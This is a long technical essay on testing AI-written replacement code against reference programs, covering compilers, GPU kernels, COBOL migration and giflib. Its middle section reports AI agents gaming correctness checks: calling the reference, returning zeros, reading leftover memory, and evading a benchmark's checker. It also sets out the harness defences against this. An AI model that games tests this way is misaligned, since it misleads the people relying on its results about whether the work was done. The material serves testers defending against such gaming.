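Seven of the 11 faults were in optimisation passes, but they were much simpler than the optimiser bugs in mature compilers. Regehr describes them as the mistakes of somebody who hadn't read the C standard carefully, and doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC. He had also thought CCC might be so specialised for its original tests that nobody could make it compile C in general, and a generator that had no part in those tests was a good way to find out.

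Regehr warns that CCC undoubtedly has more such bugs in the parts of C that Csmith and YARPGen never produce. In 2011 Csmith left out strings, floating-point numbers, dynamic memory, recursion and function pointers. If a generator never produces floating-point numbers, its tests give no evidence about floating-point arithmetic, however many of them pass. A tester should list what the generator can't produce and test those features another way.

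Shrinking a test can make it invalid. Codex once made a serious mistake when it tried to fix how CCC handled a program that had acquired undefined behaviour during shrinking. The harness should repeat its validity checks on the shrunken test before anyone acts on it.

### Shapes and sizes for GPU kernels

Tests of AI-written kernels often use a narrower range of inputs than a compiler generator provides. KernelBench draws five random sets of numbers for each problem, but always in arrays of the same *shape* (the same number of rows and columns). In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tested what such a check can miss, using 15 correct kernels and nine with planted mistakes that language models are known to make. All nine faulty kernels passed a fixed-shape check. Sarkar then ran every kernel on 30 random cases in each of two number formats, varying the shape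 and comparing the output with a 64-bit calculation. This caught all nine faulty kernels and flagged none of the correct ones.

One planted bug affected softmax, which raises e to the power of each entry and divides each result by their total. A GPU kernel reads a row in blocks of a fixed size, and a row that doesn't fill its block leaves spare slots. The kernel should fill these with −∞, because e to the power −∞ is 0 and adds nothing to the total. The faulty kernel filled them with 0, so each spare slot added e⁰, or 1, to the total. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, it gives 1/4 for each entry instead of 1/3.

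| Shapes tested | Cases in which the softmax bug caused a failure |
|---|---|
| Random mixture | 13 of 30 |
| Regular shapes only | 0 of 10 |
| Boundary shapes only | 6 of 10 |

A row of 256 entries fills its block exactly, so the bug has no effect. Programmers often use powers of two, so "typical" sizes are a particularly bad choice here. Sarkar's generator deliberately included awkward sizes, in lists such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025. When Sarkar removed the awkward sizes in a companion study, the tests found none of the bugs that depend on shape.

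Small shapes that don't fill a block are better tests of this bug than large ones because they produce larger errors. If a row of 1,025 zeros goes into a block of 2,048, the correct answers are about 0.00098 and the faulty ones about 0.00049, a difference within KernelBench's 16-bit tolerance of 0.01. A row of three zeros in a block of four gives 1/4 instead of 1/3, an error that exceeds the tolerance.

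Varying the shape explains only part of Sarkar's result. He classifies three of the nine bugs as dependent on shape. The other six, by his account, cause errors on almost every shape but had passed because the tolerance was too loose. Loose tolerance is unlikely to explain all six, because one kernel omits a factor of one half from GELU, a function common in neural networks. For an input of 1, that kernel returns about 1.68 instead of about 0.84, an error KernelBench would reject at its usual tolerance. So the fixed-shape check in the experiment was probably weaker than the checks in real benchmarks.

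Another of the six shows why the tester should vary the scale of the numbers too. RMSNorm divides each entry by the square root of the mean of the squares, and the faulty kernel left out the square root. Random test values often have a mean square close to 1, and the square root of 1 is 1, so the mistake barely changes the output. If every input is ten times larger, the mean square is about 100, and the kernel divides by 100 instead of 10. That error is larger than any sensible tolerance.

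Sarkar both planted the bugs and designed the tests, so catching all nine shows that the tests can find kinds of faults their author anticipated. Real faults may be harder to find. Sarkar cites a comparison in which seven leading fuzzers for deep-learning libraries together caught only 6.5% of real bugs. Varying the hardware added nothing in this experiment, since the results for a slightly larger set of kernels were identical on five types of GPU.

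### Existing tests and generated ones

Most programs have a test suite, and the easiest way to check a replacement is to run that suite on it. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how much these tests miss. They asked six language models to simplify or speed up short Python programs from three standard collections. A fuzzer generated 2,000 inputs for each function and 1,000 for each whole program, and a single mismatch with the original counted as a failure.

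Of the 3,538 rewrites that compiled and finished in time, 933 gave at least one different answer. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones probably do better. Of the 933 faulty rewrites, 202 (about 22%) passed every test that came with the original program, a finding more likely than the error rates to hold for newer models.

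More tests did not help much. One collection averaged 21 tests per problem and another had three, yet both missed about 22% of the faulty rewrites. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that many of the extra tests exercise the same paths through the code. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the collection with more tests also had harder programs, but it is still a good reason not to judge a test suite by the number of tests it contains.

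The fuzzer needed a specification of which inputs were legitimate. If a function expects a sorted list, two correct versions may behave differently on an unsorted one. In earlier work on the same programs, Dristi and colleagues used GPT-4 to infer such requirements and then checked them by hand. A tester who doesn't specify these requirements will get false alarms from inputs that no caller would send. Requirements that are too strict exclude legitimate inputs and hide real faults.

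### Searching for untested branches

A *branch* is one of the possible outcomes of a decision in a program, and *branch coverage* is the percentage of branches that the tests have taken. A *coverage-guided* fuzzer changes existing inputs at random, keeps any that reach new code, and changes those again.

Coverage feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts a fuzzer needs when a program checks its input in stages. Many GIF image files begin with the four bytes "GIF8". Random bytes match all four about once in 4.3 billion attempts. If the program checks one byte at a time, a coverage-guided fuzzer can find the first byte in about 256 attempts, keep it, and move on to the second, so it needs about 1,000 attempts in total. If the program compares all four bytes in one step, three correct bytes produce the same coverage as none, so the tester should give the fuzzer some valid files to start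 from.

*Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for untested branches at American Express. The company was translating programs from COBOL, a language many banks still run on mainframes, into Java. An ordinary program did the translation, and an AI agent repaired that program when the Java and COBOL versions disagreed. For each test, the harness compared which named blocks of code (called paragraphs in COBOL) each version entered, the sequence of its requests to files and databases, and its final state.

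Ferenczi and colleagues compared six methods of choosing inputs. One was *pairwise testing*, which tries every combination of values for each pair of settings, but not every combination of all the settings. Ten yes-or-no settings have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover all four combinations for each pair. Another method learned during the run which values tended to reach new branches. The six methods' final coverage differed by only two or three branches, which suggests that the harness, as it stood, could not reach the remaining code.

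The AI agent then proposed changes to the programs themselves. For example, it might add a call that forces both versions to run a blocked paragraph, or replace a value that would normally come from a database. The harness made the same change to the COBOL and the Java, and kept it only if it raised coverage and the two versions still matched. It then searched for inputs again, starting from the code that had become reachable.

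| Program | Lines of COBOL | Branches covered |
|---|---|---|
| Small open-source program | 430 | 60 of 62 (96.8%) |
| Larger open-source program | 924 | 108 of 146 (74.0%) |
| Production-like program | 4,114 | 397 of 432 (91.9%) |

On the production-like program, input search alone reached 110 of the 142 paragraphs, and the forced changes reached another 25. All 166 tests eventually matched, but the AI agent had repaired the translator whenever a test failed, so this result isn't a separate test of the repairs. Forced changes can put a program into a state that no real input could produce. Agreement in such a state is still evidence of a faithful translation, but a divergence may not matter to any user.

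Coverage shows which code no test has run, but high coverage doesn't mean the tests are good. Yang and colleagues added 10,000 programs generated by Csmith to the existing test suites of GCC and LLVM, and branch coverage rose by less than one percentage point in each. Csmith had found hundreds of bugs in those compilers, many of them in code that the existing tests already ran.

Measuring coverage in both systems makes sense because each can contain decisions that the other lacks. If an AI agent has dropped a check, as in the Oakridge experiment, the replacement has no untested branch to show that the check is missing. The old program still has that branch, and an input that reaches it may expose the omission. If the agent has added a shortcut, the extra branch is in the replacement.

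### Real files and fuzzing for giflib

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted rewrite in Rust of giflib, a C library for reading and writing GIF images. A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, gives the details. Google's Gemini model translated about 3,000 lines of C, and engineers corrected how the translation handled memory and connected to existing C code. The team then decoded more than 30 million real GIF files with both versions and required the images to match bit for bit. It also ran a fuzzer for six days, testing 200 million inputs.

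The fuzzing exposed two faults in the original C code. The decompression code handled an unusual case wrongly, and an earlier patch had introduced a fault that let the library write outside the memory it had reserved. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26740* (2026), an entry in a Spanish public catalogue of security flaws, rates the second fault as high severity. According to 何, Google had already switched to the Rust version when outside researchers reported that fault.

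Real files and fuzzed files test different things. Agreement on 30 million real images is good evidence that users will see the same pictures as before. But such a collection contains few, if any, malformed files written by an attacker, while a fuzzer produces malformed files constantly.

A harness can also miss a fault because it never calls the function that contains it. *giflib proto fuzzer* (2019) reported two bugs from a harness that decoded arbitrary GIF files. The 2026 memory fault is in the library's code for writing GIFs, so a harness that only decodes files would not reach it. The 2019 project also tried generating files that followed the structure of the GIF format, but this worked no better than ordinary coverage-guided fuzzing. The format is simple enough that randomly changing valid files often leaves them readable, which is seldom true of the source code that a compiler reads.

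### Combining kinds of input

| Inputs | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random valid inputs | Strange combinations that nobody would write by hand | Single special values, and anything the generator can't produce |
| Boundary values | Overflow, off-by-one errors and partly filled blocks | Faults at limits that the tester doesn't know about |
| Coverage-guided inputs | Faults in code behind a series of checks | Faults that need a particular value in code that has already run |
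| Recorded real inputs | Changes to behaviour that users rely on | Rare, new or hostile inputs |

Random and recorded inputs can miss different rare cases. If the replacement fails only when a 32-bit number has one particular value, random numbers will trigger the failure about once in 4.3 billion tests. A boundary test will find it immediately if the value is 0 or the largest possible number, but not if it is 8,191, the size of a buffer in the replacement. An AI agent can read the replacement's code to find such limits and test the values on either side of them. A one-in-ten-million case appears about three times in 30 million recorded files, but a case that arises only on 29 February may be missing from eleven months of records.

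AI models can also suggest inputs directly, with mixed results. Gleam is a programming language whose compiler can produce either Erlang or JavaScript, so developers can check the two outputs against each other. In *Fuzzing The Gleam Compiler* (2026), a developer asked a language model to study past bug reports and think of new edge cases. This cost about $20 and found one bug. The developer then switched to generating random programs.

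Google's security researchers had more success with a purpose-built system. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two tools that look for security flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In six months, BigSleep, which uses a language model, found 45 flaws, and Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that generates programs, found 37. Only 25% of the bugs they reported were the same. Separate experiments on flaws reported since 2023 found an overlap of about 60%. Groß considers this figure because the first method tends to underestimate the overlap. At either level of overlap, a tester using only one tool would have missed many flaws.

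These were security flaws, not differences between two programs, but the lesson probably applies here too. A fuzzer can try millions of combinations without understanding them, while a model can spot a condition that looks wrong and write an input that proves it. The model that wrote the replacement is a poor choice to do this alone, because it may miss the same case in the tests that it missed in the code.

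### Measuring the inputs with planted faults

A harness that reports no divergences may have a good replacement or poor inputs. *Mutation testing*, which the developer of the Opus port also used, helps to tell these apart. The tester makes many copies of the replacement, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the harness on every copy. Each faulty copy is a *mutant*. The proportion that the harness catches is the *mutation score*:

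mutation score = mutants caught / (mutants planted − equivalent mutants)

An *equivalent mutant* is a copy whose change doesn't affect its behaviour, so no input can reveal the change. For example, shifting the binary digits of a positive number one place right gives the same result as halving it and rounding down. Somebody often has to read the surviving mutants to decide which are equivalent, and this is usually the slowest part of the work.

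Suppose the replacement is the averaging routine (a & b) + (a ^ b)/2, the numbers run from 0 to 255, and the reference computes in a wider format. The tester uses 1,000 random pairs of numbers below 100. One mutant leaves out the division by 2, and another rounds up instead of down. The harness catches both within a few tests. A third mutant uses the plain formula (a + b)/2, which overflows when the sum reaches 256. It survives all 1,000 tests because two numbers below 100 can't add up to more than 198. The score is two out of three, and the tester can see from the surviving mutant that the tests need pairs with sums of 256 or more. Including the pair 200 and 100 in the tests catches it.

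A mutant can also survive because the comparison is too loose. The tester can easily find the cause by recording whether each input ran the changed line and whether the change altered the result. If the line never ran, the tester needs new inputs. When the result changed by less than the tolerance, the remedy is a tighter comparison rule or inputs that make the error larger, such as the small softmax rows.

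The planted faults should resemble the mistakes the replacement's author is likely to make. Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, applied the American Express method to a COBOL program of 33,429 lines. Their 849 tests covered 78.1% of its branches and exposed 61 defects, which the team then fixed. To check whether the tests would detect an agent quietly changing the business rules, they planted 450 faults in the Java version, including deleted writes, deleted calls and altered rounding. These are closer to an agent's real mistakes than the swapped plus and minus signs that simple mutation tools produce.

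If the tester keeps adding inputs until every mutant is caught, the inputs fit those particular faults and the score no longer shows how well they catch others. One solution is to set aside a third of the mutants, improve the inputs using the rest, and calculate the final score only on the mutants set aside. It also helps if one person plants the faults and another chooses the inputs. Sarkar's experiment did not separate these roles. Even a perfect score doesn't show whether the inputs can expose failures that both systems share, because the tester plants each fault only in the replacement and the reference still gives its usual answer.

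## Keeping the comparison honest when the AI is optimising against it

Testers choose where to plant faults, but real faults can collect in the gaps in the tests if the AI that writes the replacement is rewarded for passing. It earns that reward for any program that matches the reference on the test inputs, even one that doesn't do the job. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that scoring must capture what the evaluator wants and resist gaming by the model under test.

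The AI doesn't have to intend any of this. Suppose an agent writes 40 versions of a kernel and the harness keeps the fastest one that passes. If each version has a 1% chance of containing a mistake that skips work, passes the tests and runs faster than every correct version, the harness will keep a faulty kernel with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Training a model on the scores increases the risk, because the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

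Most of the evidence comes from AI-written GPU kernels, where the reference is usually a short PyTorch program and the score depends on speed. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced an agent that it said made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Import AI (2025) reported that an outside user had found kernels that avoided the correctness check through a flaw in the evaluation code. The company admitted this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Its revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times and reports a significantly smaller overall gain after excluding the affected tasks.

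### Six kinds of empty solution

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe training OpenAI's GPT-5 by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A kernel that didn't compile or gave a wrong output scored zero. A correct kernel that ran s times as fast as the output of PyTorch's own compiler scored:

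score = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − 0.8))

Under this formula, an agent can score higher on average by calling the reference than by trying to write a new kernel. Code that calls the reference is always correct, and it scores 0.55 if it runs as fast as the compiled version. A new kernel that is twice as fast scores 0.77, but an agent that tries to write one must succeed about 72% of the time to do better on average. Before this training, GPT-5 produced a correct kernel on its first attempt for only 43.7% of problems.

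Tehrani and colleagues found six kinds of empty solution. Their first defence traces the code from its starting point, follows every name it mentions, and requires at least one of those names to be a new kernel.

| Empty solution | Does tracing catch it? |
|---|---|
| Calls the reference's own operation and has no new kernel | Yes |
| Calls the reference's operation, then copies the answer with a new kernel | No |
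| Uses a new kernel for something that changes nothing, such as adding zero | No |
| Runs a new kernel and discards its result | No |
| Puts the new kernel on a branch that never runs | No |
| Defines a new kernel but never calls it | Yes |

Comparing outputs can't expose any of the six kinds, because the existing library still produces the answers. Tracing misses four of them because the new kernel's name appears in the code. Tehrani and colleagues therefore gave the code to a second copy of GPT-5, along with a list of the known kinds and an "unknown" label for new ones.

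Code that calls the reference can be a serious problem outside a benchmark. A Rust port that still calls the old C library will match it on every input, then stop working when somebody removes the library. The tester can check for this by running the replacement on a machine that doesn't have the old system.

### When skipping the work gives the right answer

One KernelBench problem multiplies two matrices, takes the largest entry in each row, subtracts the row's mean and applies GELU. After the second step each row holds a single number, which is its own mean, so the subtraction always gives zero, and GELU of zero is zero. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* that models often noticed this and wrote a kernel that just fills the output with zeros.

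These zeros are exactly right, unlike the ones that passed a loose tolerance on softmax. Hari and colleagues at NVIDIA accept that the kernel is arguably a valid optimisation, but they dropped the problem because its specification allowed an unintended shortcut. A user who needed that calculation would want the short version.

The harness can't distinguish a shortcut that is always correct from one that works only on the test inputs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives two examples of KernelBench functions that random inputs barely test. The first takes the mean of a softmax over n entries, which is always 1/n, so a kernel can safely return 1/n. The second subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero. The test inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so a kernel that always returns zero would pass, even though an input of 3 should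 give 1.

A tester can look for such problems before any replacement exists by running the reference on very different inputs and checking that its output changes. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for all 250 KernelBench problems and found three whose output is always zero. GPT-5.5 had returned zeros on all three, with measured speed-ups of 34 to 235 times. The paper removed these problems but kept three others in which algebra greatly shortens the calculation, because their outputs still depend on the input.

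### KernelBench-Verified

Zhang and colleagues asked seven models to write kernels for KernelBench and gave each model five tries per problem. They then changed the evaluation in two ways.

The first change was a set of hidden tests. KernelBench's usual inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. The hidden tests use those numbers, the same numbers multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and their negatives. A kernel has to pass all four. The negatives caught the most failures, including a GPT-5.5 kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The kernel had a measured speed-up of 374 times, and it returned any input of the size used in the test unchanged, which is correct if every number is positive.

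Other failures look like ordinary mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The formula is algebraically correct, but subtracting two nearly equal numbers magnifies rounding errors. The kernel passed with the usual inputs but was wrong by up to 0.236 with the larger ones.

The second change was to the speed baseline. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a mode called TF32 that multiplies matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, and KernelBench had timed PyTorch with it switched off, so a kernel could look fast just by using TF32.

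With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch. No other model did better. For single operations, the hidden tests cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17 and the new baseline cut it to 0.90. For chains of operations, the baseline alone cut it from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests took off another 0.03. GPT-5.5 still solved 98.4% of the problems, since one correct kernel in five tries was enough. The low scores don't mean it can't write fast kernels, because it reached 1.63 on the chains with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default.

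*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, uses different programs to judge correctness and speed. A readable PyTorch program supplies the answers, and a separate optimised program sets the time to beat.

Zhang and colleagues finally used two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to review the 453 kernels that passed the hidden tests and beat the new baseline. Both judges flagged six. After reading these by hand, Zhang and colleagues accepted two that were only tailored to the problem's array sizes and counted the other four, or 0.9% of the 453, as cheats. That count is probably too low, because Claude alone flagged eight more kernels with incorrect algebra whose errors happened to fall within the tolerance. Including them would raise the count to 12, or 2.6%.

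One of the four is hard to call a cheat. It multiplies the entries of a row one after another and stops if the running product reaches exactly zero, leaving zeros in the remaining places. Zero times any finite number is zero, so the results are wrong only if an infinity or an invalid value comes later in the row. Claude's objection that the kernel would fail on larger numbers was therefore mistaken. The speed-up is more doubtful. With random numbers below 1, the product becomes so small that it rounds to zero within about 150 of the 32,768 entries, and the kernel stops there. Most of the measured 4.3-fold speed-up would probably disappear on numbers close to 1.

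### Hidden and fresh inputs

Hidden inputs stop an agent from fitting its code to the examples it has seen. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, publishes 20 test cases for each operation and keeps another 80 hidden for the final score. Fresh random inputs on each run also stop a kernel from storing an answer and returning it later.

Every verdict on the hidden cases reveals a little about them. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent told which hidden test it failed could adjust its code to pass that test without fixing the underlying fault. It is safer to give the agent only the public cases while it works and to run the hidden ones at the end, though the agent then can't use the hidden cases to correct honest mistakes.

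Fresh inputs of the same kind still miss some faults. Zhang and colleagues counted four kernels as cheats. One of them pairs each prediction with the wrong target and averages about a billion results. Because the predictions and targets were unrelated random numbers, the right and wrong pairings gave almost the same average. Predictions that tend to match their targets, as a trained model's do, would expose the error.

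A model can also read the finished kernel and write tests for the assumptions the code appears to rely on. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* used OpenAI's o3-mini to do this on KernelBench's simplest problems. According to Zhang and colleagues, the paper found that the original tests had overestimated correctness by 31%. This method takes extra computing for each kernel, and somebody has to check that the new tests are valid.

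Zhang and colleagues also removed the test inputs from the instructions for the four problems where the agent had cheated, then asked for new kernels. None of the new kernels used the old shortcuts. The researchers did this for only four problems because someone had to describe the inputs by hand each time. An agent also needs to know the array shapes to write the fastest code, so the hidden tests vary the values but not the shapes. If users will send arrays of many shapes, the tester has to vary the shapes too.

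### Separate processes and a read-only reference

KernelBench originally ran the reference and then the new kernel in the same process. The new kernel could receive the memory the reference had just used, with the correct answers still in it, so a kernel that calculated only part of the output could pass. *Kevin* (2025) fixed this by running the new kernel first. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) instead keeps the reference's output in place until the comparison is over, so the new kernel can't receive that memory. It also restores the numerical settings before timing the reference, because some kernels had changed them for the whole process.

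Separate processes deal with more of these problems at once. Lin and colleagues prepare the reference's answers elsewhere and run each submission in its own process, with new copies of the inputs at new memory addresses. They also check that the timing functions are the same before and after the run. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) puts the kernel inside a complete AI model and runs the timer and the accuracy check in other processes. If a kernel postpones its work until after its own timer has stopped, the model still has to wait for the result, or it gives wrong output.

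As with the reference, the agent must not be able to edit the harness, because it could then weaken the assertions. The agent can still read a copy of the reference as long as the harness runs a locked one, but the agent should have no access to the hidden cases.

Isolation takes time because each process has to start up and outputs have to move between processes. It can also rule out good code. Lin and colleagues ban kernels from using several queues of GPU work at once because the timer can miss work on a second queue. They consider this acceptable for kernels used in large language models, which gain little from extra queues, but other kernels may lose a real speed-up.

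### Checking that the new code runs

A record of what the GPU executed is better evidence than the source code. Hari and colleagues compare the names of the kernels that ran with those in known libraries, and flag any attempt in which every kernel came from a library. Gao and colleagues at Huawei give no credit for speed unless they can attribute the run to the new kernel.

Requiring a replacement to run a new kernel rules out replacements that only call the reference and those whose new code never runs. In one of Hari and colleagues' set-ups, excluding library-only attempts lowered GPT-5-mini's average speed-up from 2.28 to 1.27. But a new kernel that only copies the reference's answer still passes, because it runs. The check can also reject useful work. Hari and colleagues acknowledge that a fast combination of library calls is valid code, and excluded it only because they were studying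 custom kernels.

### A physical lower bound on run time

No kernel can finish before the GPU has had time to do the arithmetic and move the data. If a task needs W operations and must move B bytes, and the GPU can perform P operations and move M bytes per second, the shortest possible time is:

T = max(W / P, B / M)

This check would have caught the ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged, even without hidden tests. The input had 4,096 × 393,216 numbers of four bytes each, so reading them all and writing the results moves about 12.9 billion bytes. The GPU in that study can move 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A kernel that did this work could be 374 times faster than PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second, which is implausible for such a simple operation.

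The check needs no list of known tricks, but it catches only extreme cases. If the lower bound on runtime is 1 millisecond and the fastest legitimate kernel takes 3, a kernel that skips half the work can finish in 1.5 without being flagged. Hari and colleagues found that the bound flagged few attempts at gaming because most didn't bring the runtime below it.

A lower bound on running time can also raise false alarms. Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers is faster than on 32-bit ones, so Hari and colleagues calculate the bound for 16-bit numbers and flag a kernel only if its time is more than 10% below that bound. Lin and colleagues note that their bound depends on the shapes of the arrays but not the values in them, so a kernel that correctly returns zeros can look impossibly fast. When a time falls below the bound, they inspect both the kernel and the bound.

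### Review by models and people

A reviewer can notice a missing step that is too small to affect the bound and doesn't change the test outputs. Hari and colleagues gave an AI reviewer the new code, the reference and a description of what the kernel should do. For GPT-5.2 in one set-up, the average speed-up was 2.85 with their checks and would have been 5.34 without any of them. The more capable models gamed the tests more often, and an agent that had found a shortcut tended to keep it in later attempts.

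The reviewer's standard has to suit what the code is for. Hari and colleagues accepted kernels with "minor issues", such as storing a copy of a network's weights that would go out of date if the weights changed. That is reasonable in a study of speed but would be a fault in a working system. A tester can expose it by changing the weights between two calls.

Telling the agent not to cheat is easier than reviewing its code, but less reliable. Hari and colleagues repeated their GPT-5-mini experiments with added instructions against gaming and library-only solutions. In one set-up, library-only attempts fell from 345 to 51, but other kinds of gaming rose from 50 to 95.

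Human review costs the most, so it makes sense to save it for the cases that matter most. In Lin and colleagues' trials, automatic checks and an AI judge flagged 14.5% of submissions. The team also has a person review a kernel before it becomes the new speed baseline. Some submissions contained precompiled machine code, which a reviewer can't easily read. Gao and colleagues at Huawei leave such files to manual review. A tester who doesn't need such files can refuse any code the harness hasn't compiled from source.

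Testers can check these defences with known attacks, much as they use planted faults to check inputs. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses one AI agent to attack a benchmark and another to repair it, then runs the same stored attacks against each version of the defences. These attacks can't cover a fault planted to trigger on one rare input, but they show whether the latest repair has reopened an old gap. Testers should also run some honest kernels, because a harness that rejects everything would stop every attack.

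## Deciding which side is wrong when they differ

Even with a secure harness, the fault behind a divergence may be in the replacement, the reference, the specification or the comparison rule. The tester can handle each divergence in six steps: reproduce it, shrink the input, group it with others that probably have the same cause, locate the fault, decide which side is wrong, and then fix the fault or record an accepted difference. A computer can do most of the first three steps, which leaves far fewer cases for people to judge.

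### Reproducing the difference

The harness should run the same input again from a clean start and check whether the outputs still differ. It can do this only if it has saved the input, the starting state, any random seeds, the versions of both systems and both outputs.

A difference that doesn't recur when the test is rerun may be due to the machine or to the order in which parallel tasks finished. But a few clean reruns don't rule out a rare fault. If a fault appears in 1 run in 100, the tester needs about 300 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

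### Shrinking the input

Random programs from a generator such as Csmith often exceed 100 KB, and only a few lines may cause the difference. Those lines are usually found by *delta debugging*, an automatic search that Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000) describe in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*. The search splits the input in half and tests each half. If one half still causes the difference, the search keeps it and starts again. If neither does, it cuts the input into smaller pieces, tests each piece alone, and then tests the input with each piece removed in turn. It stops when removing any single remaining piece makes the difference disappear.

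Suppose an order file has eight lines, and the old and new billing programs produce different results only when line 3 (a discount) and line 6 (a refund) are both present. The search runs as follows, with some unsuccessful attempts omitted.

| Lines tested | Outputs | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 alone, then 5–8 alone | Agree | Cut the file into quarters |
| 3–8 | Differ | Discard lines 1 and 2 |
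| 3–6 | Differ | Discard lines 7 and 8 |
| 3, 5, 6 | Differ | Discard line 4 |
| 3, 6 | Differ | Discard line 5 |
| 3 alone, then 6 alone | Agree | Stop |

Zeller and Hildebrandt's tool reduced 896 lines of a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser to a single line. In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002), they recommend building this reduction into the test system so that it simplifies every failure automatically.

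Deleting pieces one at a time works less well on source code because, for example, removing an opening bracket without the closing one leaves a program that won't compile. C-Reduce, a tool that Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012) present in *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, makes changes that keep the program whole, such as removing both brackets together, deleting a function's argument along with the matching value in every call, or replacing a + b with a. It repeats these changes until none of them helps. On 98 programs that triggered compiler bugs, its results were on average more than 25 times smaller than those of a tool that deletes lines.

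Shrinking can also replace the original fault with a meaningless difference. Regehr and colleagues give the example of a C program that sets x to 2 and returns x + 1. The program should return 3, but a faulty compiler makes it return something else. If the tool deletes the line that sets x, the outputs may still differ, but only because x no longer has a defined value. GCC and Clang, both correct compilers, give different results for this version. Once the tool accepts the shortened program, further shrinking is unlikely to get back to the original fault.

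An AI agent asked to fix the replacement may then look for a fault that isn't there, and change correct code until it copies whatever the reference happened to do. This is a particular risk when the agent has little other information. Regehr gave Codex only the shrunken programs and two good compilers, GCC and LLVM. One such program misled it, though he easily noticed and threw the work away.

*Test-case Reducers Are Underappreciated Debugging Tools* describes a simpler safeguard than rechecking every shortened program for undefined behaviour. The reference must still return its original answer after each deletion. In the example above, it would have to return 3, which it probably wouldn't do without the line that sets x. But this requirement also blocks useful deletions when every line contributes to the answer, as in a program that adds up a list.

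The same post deals with faults that appear only sometimes. If a program fails in a third of its runs, a check that requires three failures in a row will accept the original input only about 4% of the time, so shrinking can hardly begin. Requiring at least one failure in three runs raises that to about 70%. The post's author starts with the loose check and changes to the strict one if the shortened program fails more often.

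### Grouping by probable cause

A night of fuzzing can produce thousands of divergences from a few dozen faults. In *Taming Compiler Fuzzers*, Chen, Groce and colleagues traced 3,799 failing tests for one version of GCC to 46 bugs. Some bugs turned up thousands of times as often as others. Chen and colleagues know of several compiler developers who stopped using Csmith because sorting through its results took too long, even though it was still finding bugs.

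Shrinking helps with grouping because different inputs may shrink to the same text. Of 2,501 tests that crashed GCC, 1,797 were duplicates after shrinking. Shrinking helped much less with wrong answers, where 23 of 1,298 tests were duplicates.

Chen and colleagues therefore sorted the remaining tests so that a developer would see different bugs early. Each test after the first is the one least like any already listed. Similarity can depend on the text of the test or on which parts of the compiler it runs. A developer using this order would find the distinct wrong-answer bugs 2.6 times as fast as in a random order, and the distinct crash bugs 32 times as fast. The method can also move tests that resemble known bugs to the end of the list.

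Fixing the most common faults first makes sense because they can hide rare ones. After each fix, the harness should rerun every saved divergence. Those that disappear probably had the same cause, even if they were in different groups.

### Locating a fault in the Linux kernel

If both systems should calculate the same intermediate values, the tester can record them and look for the first one that differs. This doesn't work when two compilers each build the same kernel, because their machine code differs throughout even when both are right. The kernel is also one huge test that works or fails as a whole.

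Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes sixteen copies of Claude writing a compiler together. They worked well in parallel while each had a different failing test, but when compiling the kernel they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini wrote a harness that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. Each agent could now work on different bugs in different files.

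Giving Claude's compiler only a small share of the files makes each fault easier to isolate. Suppose it would miscompile five of the kernel's files and is given a random tenth of all the files. The build then contains none of the five about 59% of the time and exactly one about 33% of the time, so about four in five failed builds have a single bad file. If Claude's compiler compiled 1,000 files and one is bad, repeatedly halving the set of suspect files finds it in about ten builds.

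Halving doesn't work when two files fail only together. Carlini found such pairs after the files worked individually, and used delta debugging to identify them. He doesn't explain their cause, but one could arise when a file passes a small number to a function in another file and the number leaves some bits of its storage unused. Suppose GCC clears those bits both when passing a number and when receiving one, while Claude's compiler does neither. The leftover bits then cause a failure only when Claude's compiler handles both files, because GCC would clear them if it compiled either one.

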